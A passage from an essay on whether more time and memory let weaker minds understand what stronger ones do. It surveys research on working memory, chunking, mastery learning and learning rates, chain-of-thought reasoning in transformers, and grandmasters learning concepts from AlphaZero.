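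The theorems also have little bearing on Striepe's objection, because they count all of a machine's memory together. A universal Turing machine needs only a small, fixed number of states, and everything else can go on the tape. If understanding something were the same as computing it, a tiny working memory and a big enough notebook would be enough to understand anything. Theorems about tapes can't establish whether people need to hold the parts of an idea in mind together before they can see why it is true, because that is a question about human thinking. Aaronson is similarly modest in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), offering complexity theory as a source of useful perspectives on philosophical problems without claiming that it "dissolves" them.

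## What more memory and more time do for people

Striepe's objection depends on how many connected parts a person can keep in mind at once. Psychologists have measured this number and tried to increase it with practice. Since the 1960s, researchers have also argued about whether slower learners end up understanding as much as faster ones if they get enough time.

### How many things people can keep in mind

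In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items at once. In *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010), Nelson Cowan estimates that young adults can hold only three to five meaningful items. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*, a paper about modelling memory, attributes the difference to long-term memory and grouping, which raise the number people can hold from about four to about seven.

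A "meaningful item" can contain several smaller ones. Zhijian Chen and Cowan taught people pairs of words until each pair was familiar, then had them recall lists while repeating the word "the", which stopped them from rehearsing. People remembered about three units, whether the units were single words or learned pairs, so learning the pairs let them recall more words.

Researchers still debate how to define and measure this limit, according to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*. *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) argues that it applies to the temporary links between items. Oberauer gave people lists of words and tested them on a word picked at random. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but the wrong answer was nearly always another word from the same list. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of which went where. If Oberauer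 is right, Striepe has identified the weak point of human memory, because seeing how an idea fits together requires keeping track of links.

Halford, who thinks that working memory explains much of the gap between humans and other animals, has used statistical interactions to test how many linked variables people can handle. Suppose customers rate fresh chocolate cakes 3 points above frozen ones, but fresh carrot cakes only 1 point above. The effect of freshness is 2 points larger for chocolate cakes than for carrot cakes, so freshness and flavour interact. If that difference is 2 points for plain cakes but 5 points for iced ones, three variables interact, and a reader has to compare differences between differences.

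Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, asked people to interpret graphs of interactions between variables. People were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. Halford and his colleagues concluded that four variables are about the most a person can process at once. The participants were academics used to interpreting this kind of data, according to *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005), so inexperience is unlikely to explain the result.

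Someone with a pencil could still measure a five-way interaction. If each variable has two values, the graph has 32 bars. She would do 16 subtractions to find the effects of freshness, 8 to compare those effects in pairs, and then 4, 2 and 1 more, or 31 in all. The answer would be correct, but she might not be able to say what it meant about cakes. Halford and his colleagues chose problems that are hard to break into smaller tasks because they wanted to know what people can process together. Their result therefore supports Striepe's claim that there is a limit, but it doesn't show whether a patient person with a notebook could get past it.

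In a 2005 University of Queensland press release, Halford warned that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task that leaves something out. A person studying a more capable mind's theory might do the same, and believe she understood it when she had understood only a simpler theory.

### Eighty digits

People usually get around a small working memory by chunking, which means learning to treat several items as one unit. The best-known example is S.F., a student whom the psychologists Anders Ericsson and William Chase trained to remember digits. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes the procedure. An experimenter read out digits at one per second and S.F. repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he got them right and one digit shorter if he got them wrong. On the first day he managed seven digits, which is average. He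 practised for 264 sessions over two years, and his best result was 82.

S.F. was a keen runner, and he began to hear groups of digits as running times. For example, he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group couldn't be a time, he often treated it as an age. He also learned to put the groups in a fixed arrangement of places, so he could recall them in order. Chase and Ericsson call this arrangement a retrieval structure. With practice he became faster at storing and retrieving the groups.

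Other people have also learned to recall long strings of digits, as S.F. did. Chase and Ericsson taught his system to a second person, who reached 68 digits after 286 sessions. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two more people with average memories who were trained to recall 80 to 90 digits, using historical dates or concrete nouns instead of running times.

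*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), the first report on S.F., concludes that with a suitable system "there is seemingly no limit to memory performance with practice". But his skill worked only for digits. When the researchers read him consonants, he could remember about six. His groups of digits also stayed at three or four digits each. Ericsson and Chase inferred that he had learned to store digits quickly in long-term memory, and that his short-term memory had not grown.

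A chess master who sees a position from a game for five or ten seconds can remember nearly all of it, while a novice remembers three or four pieces. If the pieces are in random places, the master does as badly as the novice. In another experiment, experienced programmers recalled about 18 lines of a real program but only 6 when its lines were in scrambled order. In both cases, the experts remember more because they recognise familiar patterns.

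Chase and Ericsson go further than the 1980 report and say that working memory itself grows with skill, because experts can retrieve what they need from long-term memory almost as fast as if they had been holding it in mind. This would support Egan's argument. Writing on paper is too slow to serve as a larger working memory, but a well-trained long-term memory might be fast enough, without an implant.

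S.F. is weak evidence for this, since he never had to relate the fifth digit to the sixtieth. The chess master is a better example because she uses the patterns to choose moves. Chunks can also contain other chunks. If someone can combine four parts into one unit, then four of those units into a larger one, after ten rounds a single unit stands for more than a million parts. A person with a small working memory could therefore master a very large idea, if it can be built up this way.

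Chunking may not work for some ideas, because a chunk hides its contents. Halford gives the example of speed. A physicist can treat speed as a single quantity and combine it with others, but she isn't then thinking of it as distance divided by time. To see what happens to the speed when the distance doubles, she has to unpack it, and then it takes up more room again. Chunking would fail for an idea that made sense only when someone considered the contents of several chunks at once. The five-variable graphs might be a small example, although perhaps a statistician who spent years on such graphs would learn to recognise patterns in them, as the chess master does.

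### Training working memory

Chunking gets more out of the same working memory, but psychologists have also tried to enlarge working memory with exercises. In one popular exercise, the n-back task, a person sees a series of letters and presses a key whenever a letter matches the one two places earlier, or three or four as she improves. Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported in 2008 that people who practised a version of this for a few weeks also improved on reasoning tests they hadn't practised.

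Jacky Au and colleagues (2015) combined 20 studies of this exercise in healthy adults and found an average gain in reasoning of about a quarter of a standard deviation, equivalent to three or four IQ points. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) looked at many more kinds of training, in 145 comparisons from 87 publications. People got better at memory tasks like the ones they had practised, but they showed no convincing improvement in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic compared with people who had spent the time on some other activity.

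People who have just finished weeks of brain training may expect to do better and try harder. A group that did nothing wouldn't have this expectation, so comparing the trainees with it makes the training look more effective. The larger review is therefore more convincing, and the best estimate is that these exercises do little or nothing for reasoning.

A larger working memory may still be useful. The exercises probably failed to produce one, so they can't show what it would do. *Critique of Paper*, by the mathematics teacher Justin Skycak, quotes a 2014 study by Mark McDaniel and colleagues in which people learned from examples how one quantity depended on another. Those who already had more working memory were more likely to work out the rule and less likely to memorise the examples. The rule-learners could apply what they had learned to new cases, which is one test of understanding. This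 is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if Striepe were right.

### Reasoning tests without a time limit

Removing the time limit from a reasoning test changes people's rankings a little, but most of the differences between them remain, which suggests that they differ in more than speed. Oliver Wilhelm and Ralf Schulze (2002) found that mental speed matters more to scores on timed reasoning tests than on untimed ones, so a slow, careful person should do relatively better without a time limit. But Ronald Hamel and Verena Schmittmann (2006) used Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern, and found that scores after 20 minutes adequately predicted scores with no time limit.

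Extra time can widen the gap between stronger and weaker students. Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Edward Curley (2004) studied the SAT, an American university admissions test whose sections are scored from 200 to 800. They gave some students fewer questions in the same number of minutes. This raised verbal scores by less than 10 points and mathematics scores by less than 30. Students with high scores gained the most, and students who scored 400 or lower gained nothing.

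One explanation is that the weaker students had already answered every question they knew how to answer. Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell gave a more detailed account of such failures in *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (1990). They wrote two programs to solve Raven's puzzles, one that did about as well as a typical college student and one that did about as well as the best students. The better program could find more abstract patterns and keep track of more goals at once. Running the weaker program for longer wouldn't have given it either ability.

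These results are evidence against the idea that less able people are only slower at the same thinking. But an "untimed" test usually lasts about an hour, and nobody teaches the person anything during it. Someone who can't solve a puzzle in an hour might solve it after a week of lessons on similar puzzles, so researchers also have to study learning to test whether time makes up for ability.

### Aptitude as the time a learner needs

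The psychologist John Carroll proposed in *A Model of School Learning* (1963) that aptitude is the time someone needs to learn a task under the best teaching conditions, rather than how much they can learn. In his model, how much of a task a student learns depends on the time she spends divided by the time she needs. If a class spends 10 hours on long division, a student who needs 10 hours will learn it, and one who needs 30 will learn only part of it. Bad teaching increases the time needed, particularly for students who have trouble following instructions. A student may spend less time than she needs because the school doesn't offer enough or because she gives up.

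Carroll's model fits the view that a weaker mind is only slower, but it doesn't prove it. A student who could never learn something would also fit the formula, because the time she needed would be infinite.

In *Learning for Mastery* (1968), Benjamin Bloom used the model to predict that about 95 percent of students could learn a school subject to a high standard if they had enough time and the right help. Under his method, a class studies a short unit and takes a test. Students who score below the standard, often 80 or 90 percent, get extra teaching before they move on. Bloom later added that under good conditions most students come to learn at very similar speeds, since nobody starts a new unit without understanding the last one. In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023), Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues say that he gave no evidence for this second claim.

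Marshall Arlin tested Bloom's claim in the early 1980s. He found that slower students reached the standard but kept needing much more time than faster ones from unit to unit. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, also say that early research found substantial differences in learning rate. Arlin's results fit Carroll's model well enough, but they are a problem for Bloom because a school has to find the extra hours, and while the slower students catch up, the faster ones either wait or get further ahead.

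Robert Slavin raised the same difficulty in *Mastery Learning Reconsidered* (1987). He reviewed studies that compared whole classes for at least four weeks. Bloom's method made essentially no difference on standardised tests. It had a moderate benefit on tests that the experimenters wrote to match the lessons, with little sign that the benefit lasted. James Kulik, Chen-Lin Kulik and Robert Bangert-Drowns (1990) reviewed a wider range of 108 studies and were more positive. They found that mastery programmes raised exam scores by about half a standard deviation, enough to lift an average student above nearly 70 percent of the comparison group. Weaker students seemed to gain more than stronger ones.

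Both reviews are about what schools can do in a term or a year. Slavin's result suggests that schools are unlikely to close the gap without more lessons, but it provides little evidence about Egan's claim, since none of these students had anything like unlimited time. The criticism weakens Bloom's second claim more than his first, that nearly everyone can eventually master an ordinary school subject.

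### Do students learn at the same rate?

Koedinger and his colleagues revived Bloom's second claim with far more data. They used records from 6,946 students who together answered about 1.3 million practice questions in computer-based courses, from primary school to university, in mathematics, science and languages. The software gave feedback on each answer. The researchers divided each course into small skills, such as subtracting when the answer is negative, and estimated how much each student knew about a skill when practice began and how much she improved with each question.

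A typical student began with about 65 percent of answers correct and needed around seven questions to reach 80 percent. The next table shows how many questions students at the 25th and 75th percentiles needed. In each row, students differ in one respect and are typical in the other.

| What differs | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge at the start of practice | 13 questions | 4 questions |
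| Improvement per question | 8 questions | 7 questions |

Students therefore differed a lot in where they began but very little in how fast they improved. Koedinger and his colleagues infer that gaps in achievement come mainly from unequal opportunity, and that anyone with good conditions and enough practice will master advanced calculus. "No matter who you are, you can do it," Koedinger said in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*.

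Others have found the same pattern. Simpson and colleagues applied the method to more than 15,000 students using MATHia, a mathematics program made by their employer, Carnegie Learning. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* examined more than 612,000 interactions with a chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students with weak mathematics backgrounds started out knowing less but learned at nearly the same rate as the others.

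The students had usually had a lecture or a reading before they began to practise, and Skycak's main criticism is that Koedinger's method counts what they learned from it as prior knowledge. Suppose two students have never seen a topic before. After the same lesson, one gets 75 percent of the questions right and needs three or four more questions to reach 80 percent. The other gets 55 percent right and needs 13. Most people would say the first learned faster, but on Koedinger's measure the two have almost the same learning rate, because it adjusts for how much harder it is to improve a high score.

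Skycak also compares a boy he tutored with a class he taught. The boy learned calculus from an hour's conversation a week and about 400 problems over a year. The five pupils in the class had daily lessons and answered about 4,000 questions each. The boy got the top mark, 5, in the national exam, while the class averaged 3.6. The comparison isn't clean, because Skycak had already been discussing mathematics with the boy every weekend for three years. But those conversations seem unlikely to explain all of the tenfold difference in the number of problems.

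Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, found a more basic problem. They repeated Koedinger's analysis on the 26 of his 27 datasets they could access and got nearly the same results. But some students had practised a skill only a few times and others more than a hundred times. When Lee and colleagues used only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in starting knowledge hardly changed, but the spread in learning rates increased in 18 of the 20 datasets where they could do this, and typically more than doubled.

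One likely reason is that people improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Koedinger's method fits a single straight line to all of a student's attempts at a skill. If students each make a hundred attempts, most of those come after they have stopped improving much, so all their lines are nearly flat. Many programs also move students on once they have mastered a skill, so the fastest learners leave the fewest answers to analyse.

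The choice of which attempts to count can have a large effect. In one dataset of 51 high-school geometry students, a student one standard deviation above the average learned about 1.4 times as fast as one a standard deviation below it in long runs of practice, with more than ten attempts. In short runs, the stronger student learned about three times as fast. Lee and colleagues don't say which figure is right, but researchers can't conclude that students learn at the same rate if the result depends this much on this choice. Simpson and colleagues used the same kind of model, so their replication doesn't remove the problem.

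Some independent evidence suggests that one kind of learning varies little between people. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* reports four experiments on implicit learning, in which people get better at a sequence of movements without trying to learn it. Nobody learned consistently faster than anyone else, although the same people differed reliably in working memory and processing speed. Perhaps people gain about equally from each repetition of a small step but differ in how many steps they can combine. That would fit both Koedinger's results and Halford's, and it would mean that similar learning rates for small skills are poor evidence about understanding a large theory.

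### A threshold for physics and mathematics

Stephen Hsu and James Schombert, two physicists at the University of Oregon, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Data Mining the University* (2010). They compared the SAT scores of 4,420 graduates with their grades in advanced courses in their main subject. In most subjects, some students with low scores did very well, and Hsu and Schombert suggest that they made up for their scores with hard work. But in physics and mathematics, no student who had scored below about 600 on the mathematics section averaged 3.5 out of 4, roughly what a graduate school requires. About three-quarters of SAT takers score below 600 on that section.

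They concluded that even a very determined student who scores below that is unlikely to master university physics. If they're right, hard work can't always make up for lower ability, at least within a degree course.

But the sample was small, with 77 physics graduates and 60 mathematics graduates. Their average mathematics scores were 647 and 662, so probably only about thirty of them scored below 600. Students who do badly in physics also tend to switch to another subject, which removes them from the data. Hsu and Schombert describe their evidence as "modest". In *Nonlinear Psychometric Thresholds for Physics and Mathematics* (2010), they tried to account for students who switch by adding 826 terms of grades from a first physics course that many take before switching, and they found nearly the same threshold.

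They also offer an explanation for the threshold. The chance of getting an A in a single term rises smoothly with SAT score, but a student needs about eight As in sixteen terms to average 3.5. If her chance of an A is one in two each term, she has a 60 percent chance of getting at least eight. If it is one in four, this falls to less than 3 percent, and if it is one in ten, to less than one in ten thousand. A gradual difference in ability therefore looks like a sharp threshold when a student has to succeed many times, even if there is no concept that the weaker student can't grasp.

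Grades also measure what a student has learned by a fixed date. Under Carroll's model, someone who needs three terms to learn what others learn in one will get poor grades in every course, even if she could eventually learn all of it. The students in Hsu and Schombert's study all had about the same number of weeks, so the results can't distinguish a slow student from one who would never understand.

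Hsu and Schombert leave open whether the SAT measures ability or preparation. They report that students' SAT scores correlate at about 0.75 with their scores on a similar test taken around the end of university, so four years of higher education evidently did little to change how the students ranked. But most of those students didn't spend the four years working on whatever had held their scores down. Hsu and Schombert say that to find out, researchers would need to give low-scoring students extra help and see how far they got.

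Research on teaching physics hasn't filled this gap, partly because of whom it studies. According to *The demographics of physics education research* (2017), the students in that research are better prepared in mathematics than physics students as a whole. Koedinger's students were also a selected group, because they had enrolled in the courses they were practising for. Hardly anyone in the data was therefore attempting material far beyond their ability.

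### Decades of good teaching

Nobody has given a struggling learner, such as one of the adults in Patel's literacy example, decades of ideal teaching. Koedinger's records cover hours or weeks of practice, S.F. trained for two years, and a degree takes about four. Ericsson estimated that becoming an expert takes around 10,000 hours, but the people who complete them have chosen to carry on, often because it was going well. We know very little about what would happen to the people who stop if they continued.

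Skycak quotes one person who stopped, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who loved mathematics and went to graduate school to study it. He says he discovered an "abstraction ceiling" in his head. He first says that he couldn't absorb the ideas he needed, then corrects himself and says that he could absorb them, but only at a snail's pace, and that his understanding stayed blurry and had to be constantly refreshed. This could describe someone who needed another twenty years to understand the ideas clearly or someone who never would have, and Hofstadter doesn't seem to know which he was.

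If a student has to keep refreshing what she has learned, slowness could become a permanent limit. Skycak says that teaching some students is like writing a program when a tenth of the code disappears every day, while for his best pupil the loss is below a hundredth. He offers these figures as an illustration and didn't measure them. Suppose a student learns 10 new ideas a day and forgets a tenth of everything she knows each day. Once she knows 100 ideas, she forgets as many each day as she learns, so she makes no further progress however long she continues. If she forgot only a hundredth each day, she would level off at 1,000. She could therefore understand a theory that required knowing 500 ideas at the same time only in the second case, although she learns at the same speed in both.

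Real forgetting is less severe than this, since people forget more slowly each time they review something. Egan could add that a notebook would preserve the wording of all 500 ideas for a learner to reread. But she would still have to understand each idea again when she came back to it, and if that took too long, she might no longer understand the first by the time she reached the last.

A trial lasting decades would also have to account for ageing. Someone who began lessons at 20 might be 60 by the end, and people usually become slower and hold less in working memory with age. If she failed, her ageing brain might be the reason. Deutsch and Egan are talking about a mind that has as long as it needs and doesn't wear out, and experiments on living people can't test such a mind.

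## What weaker machines gain from more computation, and what people learn from stronger ones

Researchers can run the same computer program for ten times as long and see which extra problems it solves. They could never test a student this way, because a student would get bored and grow older. Some programs also play chess and Go better than any living person, so researchers can test whether people can learn what these programs have found.

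### Answering at once and writing out the steps

Most of the language models behind today's chatbots are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, but the layers run one after another. A network with 50 layers therefore does 50 rounds of work to produce each token, whether the question is one line long or a thousand.

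Suppose five cups stand in a row with a different coloured ball under each, and the question lists 1,000 rearrangements of the cups. A person would follow them one by one. A network could combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, which leaves 500, then keep pairing the results until one is left after ten rounds. But a list of a million takes 20 rounds, so a network that uses this method with a fixed number of layers will fail if the list is long enough. The difficulty is that the order of the rearrangements matters. If the question were only whether the list had an odd or even number of entries, the network could count them all together. Theorists believe, but haven't proved, that no method can track five cups in a fixed number of rounds for lists of every length.

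The model can get around this by writing down where the balls are after each rearrangement. Computer scientists call these steps a chain of thought. Each new token takes another pass through all the layers, and the model can read what it has already written, so to write line 600 it only has to apply one more rearrangement to line 599. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps a slightly idealised transformer. In the table, n is the length of the question in tokens.

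| Steps the model may write | If n is 1,000 | What it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that yield to a fixed number of parallel rounds |
| About log n | About 10 | Little or nothing more |
| About n | 1,000 | Also anything a finite automaton can do, such as following the cups |
| About n² | 1 million | Also whether a network of one-way streets leads from one junction to another |
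| Any fixed power of n | 1 billion for n³ | Exactly what a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of steps it can write. The transformer records the machine's state and tape contents in the tokens it writes.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result and tested it by training small transformers on four tasks. Networks could do the easiest, adding numbers as on a clock face, without writing anything down. The other three were combining rearrangements, squaring a number repeatedly, and computing the output of a circuit of logic gates. On these, networks that wrote out their steps succeeded with only a few layers, while those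 that had to answer at once needed a great many layers or failed completely.

These results illustrate Egan's notebook well. If the theorists' conjectures are right, a small fixed network that can write down intermediate steps can solve problems that the same network could never solve without them. But the theorems are about what a transformer could do with ideal settings, and they don't show that training would find those settings. Li and colleagues had to train their networks to write useful steps. An untrained network would write nonsense, as the ant would in its notebooks. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that a large model probably couldn't write as many steps in practice as the last row of the table allows.

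### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers led by Parshin Shojaee and Iman Mirzadeh tested how well real models used their written steps on puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

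Models trained to reason at length did well on medium-sized puzzles but got everything wrong beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle hardly helped. This looked like a limit that extra time wouldn't remove.

Alex Lawsen objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test caused part of the failure. The models had to list every move, and for the larger towers the list could exceed their output limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which a small boat has to carry a group across without leaving certain people together, had no solution, yet the models lost marks for not solving them. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they wrote one.

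That is a strong objection for the Tower of Hanoi, because someone who can write the program understands the puzzle better than someone who copies out 32,767 moves without a slip. But it doesn't cover another of the Apple researchers' results. A model that could get 31 moves right in the Tower of Hanoi failed river crossings that needed only 11. The researchers suggested that it had seen few examples of river crossings in training. If so, the model lacked the right method for them, and more room to write wouldn't have supplied it.

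The Apple study tested models from early 2025. The mathematical proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 took far more reasoning than a river crossing with 11 moves, so the study can't have found a permanent limit on what such machines can do.

### Trading practice for search

Extra thinking time can sometimes replace a good deal of training. Andy Jones measured this trade-off in the board game Hex, where two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect one pair of opposite sides. He used programs modelled on AlphaZero, which DeepMind designed to learn a game by playing against itself, given only the rules. These programs have a neural network that suggests promising moves and a search that follows those moves several turns ahead.

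In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search. A program with a hundredth as much training as another would therefore need about 225 times as much search to play equally well. Jones was surprised that search could replace training so easily. He suggested that this is because a program searching during a game only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to prepare it for every position.

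Jones had also wondered whether playing strength would jump at certain amounts of computation. It rose smoothly instead, as one would expect if the weaker programs were only slower. But Hex has a finite number of positions, so any program that searches correctly will eventually play perfectly and catch up with stronger ones. Jones's contribution was to show that the extra computation needed was moderate over the range he tested. He warns that the smooth curves might be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules.

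### Two hundred and fifty-six attempts

A weaker language model can also get closer to a stronger one's results by trying the same problem many times. If it gets a problem right in 1 percent of attempts, it has about a 10 percent chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts and about a 92 percent chance in 256.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this to examine how companies train models to reason. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kind of reasoning that succeeded more likely next time. This usually raises scores a lot. Yue and colleagues asked whether the trained model had gained new abilities or now found in one attempt what the original (base) model would have found in many.

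The trained models did better than the base models on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every set of mathematics problems. In one case, a base model given 128 attempts solved around 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version. During another training run, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell. Tests on programming and on problems about pictures showed the same pattern.

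Lucky guesses might have explained this, so the researchers read the working for some of the hardest problems. In one set of 25 that the base model had solved, 24 had at least one correct answer reached by sound reasoning. They concluded that the training had made the models more efficient but had taught them no new reasoning, and had somewhat narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

The base model is a good example of a mind that needs only time, except that it gets help from a checking program. Yue and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of the model's attempts is right, and the program picks out the right one. Without the program, the base model might be unable to pick out the right one from 256 different answers. Noticing errors is one of the tests of understanding, and here the program does it for the model. The researchers also point out that random typing would eventually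 produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. This is the same method as Levin's search, and nobody would say that it involves understanding the problems.

Their conclusion may not hold for all reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training that follows a curriculum. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change the result, and they mention games, where reinforcement learning has found strategies that nobody taught the program. AlphaZero, for example, started with random moves and became stronger than any human player.

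Training a small model on the written reasoning of a much stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, did widen the range of problems the small model could solve, which practice and repetition had not done. The trained model clearly outperformed its base version at every number of attempts tested.

### Getting a concept out of AlphaZero

People might also learn from a stronger machine, but AlphaZero can't explain its chess, and what it has learned is stored in the settings of its neural network. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many familiar human chess concepts in those settings, even though the program had not been trained on human games. AlphaZero had evidently arrived at some of the same ideas as people, despite being a very different kind of mind.

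Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people didn't already have. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves, because these positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training. In each position, AlphaZero's search selects one line of play and rejects others. For each position along a line, the network computes thousands of internal numbers.

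The researchers looked for a way of weighting those numbers that would give a higher score all along the preferred line than along the rejected ones, while ignoring as many of the numbers as possible. Suppose there were only three numbers, 5, 2 and 7 in the preferred line and 5, 6 and 3 in a rejected one. Counting only the third would give scores of 7 and 3, so the third number might represent whatever made the preferred line attractive. When a plan works by preventing something, the score should instead be lower along the preferred line. Each weighting found this way was a candidate concept.

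Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept could be taught, they collected positions that illustrated it. As the student, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than one in five of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on a concept improved much more on new examples of it. With a small set of positions, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

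The researchers needed a student that didn't yet know the concept, and this requirement eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then checked whether each remaining concept was easier to build from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in games between human grandmasters, and dropped 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would have survived both steps.

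This is a reasonable way to find unfamiliar ideas, but it can't prove that no person ever had them. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it.

### Four grandmasters

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the acknowledgements in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the earlier version of the study. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. First they tried to find the best move in four positions for each concept. Then they studied those positions again with AlphaZero's move and the main lines it had calculated. Finally they tried new positions based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which positions shared a concept.

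| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 (25 percent) to 24 out of 51 (47 percent). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one of the positions, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then brings it back to a square it could have reached in one move. The detour takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn leaves the black king weaker. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who saw this position first chose the direct bishop move, but after studying AlphaZero's line called the detour "clever" and explained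 what was wrong with Black's pawn move. This player's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four on new positions for the same concept.

The grandmaster therefore passed two of the tests of understanding, by explaining something a stronger machine had found and applying it to new cases. But he may not have grasped the concept itself. Schut and colleagues describe it only roughly, as a mixture of exploiting weaknesses and improving one's own pieces while holding back the opponent's, and they admit that what its examples have in common may not be obvious. The grandmaster may have understood the plan in each position separately, and then found two good moves, without seeing what AlphaZero's network represents as a single concept.

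Another concept involved giving up material to gain space. Before any teaching, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's first move in a position but missed a quiet queen move that was part of the plan. He or she later chose the wrong move in a new position. The researchers suggest that this concept may be inherently difficult or that four examples weren't enough. We can't tell from this whether the grandmaster was unable to learn the concept or just slow to learn it.

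The study was small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves, although they think players at this level look for such moves anyway. The scores may also understate what the players learned, because in the last round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else, which counted as a mistake.

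The filtering matters more to this dispute than the size of the study. The researchers kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. If the program also has concepts that can't be taught this way, the grandmasters never saw them. The study therefore shows that people can learn some of what a stronger machine knows, which Rees and McGinn could readily accept. A person also can't acquire AlphaZero's ability to examine huge numbers of continuations. Schut and colleagues point out that the program can choose complicated positions that a human player would avoid for fear of making a mistake.

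### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have been learning from stronger machines for longer, and in much greater numbers. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program stronger than any human to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Move quality had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after programs overtook people. Players also began to make more moves that hadn't appeared in earlier games, and these new moves were better than those of the past.

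These players had years to study with the machines, while the grandmasters had only a few positions. But a professional can memorise a program's opening moves without knowing why they work, and a move that is new to the human record may be one the machine already plays. The study is good evidence that having stronger players to learn from makes people play better. Finding out how much they understand would take a different kind of test, such as asking players to explain the moves or to punish an opponent who gets them slightly wrong.

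### New words for machine ideas

The grandmasters had to learn from examples because nobody had words for AlphaZero's concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim (Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study) argue that people should invent new words for such concepts. If we describe a machine's idea in existing words, we may mistake it for the nearest human idea and miss what is new about it. A new word can stand for exactly the machine's idea, and people can learn its meaning through use.

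They taught a language model new words of this kind by adding each one to its vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent it. One word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied.

People used both of these words to teach a machine something they already understood. Teaching people a machine's concept is harder, because nobody can adjust a few numbers in a person's head as they can in a machine. A word for the concept would still help people discuss it and treat it as one unit, as they do with other chunks. But like Thurston's phrase about the derivative, it would help only people who had learned the ideas behind it. If McGinn were right that we can't form some concept, naming it wouldn't help us.

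### Seven hundred manuscripts

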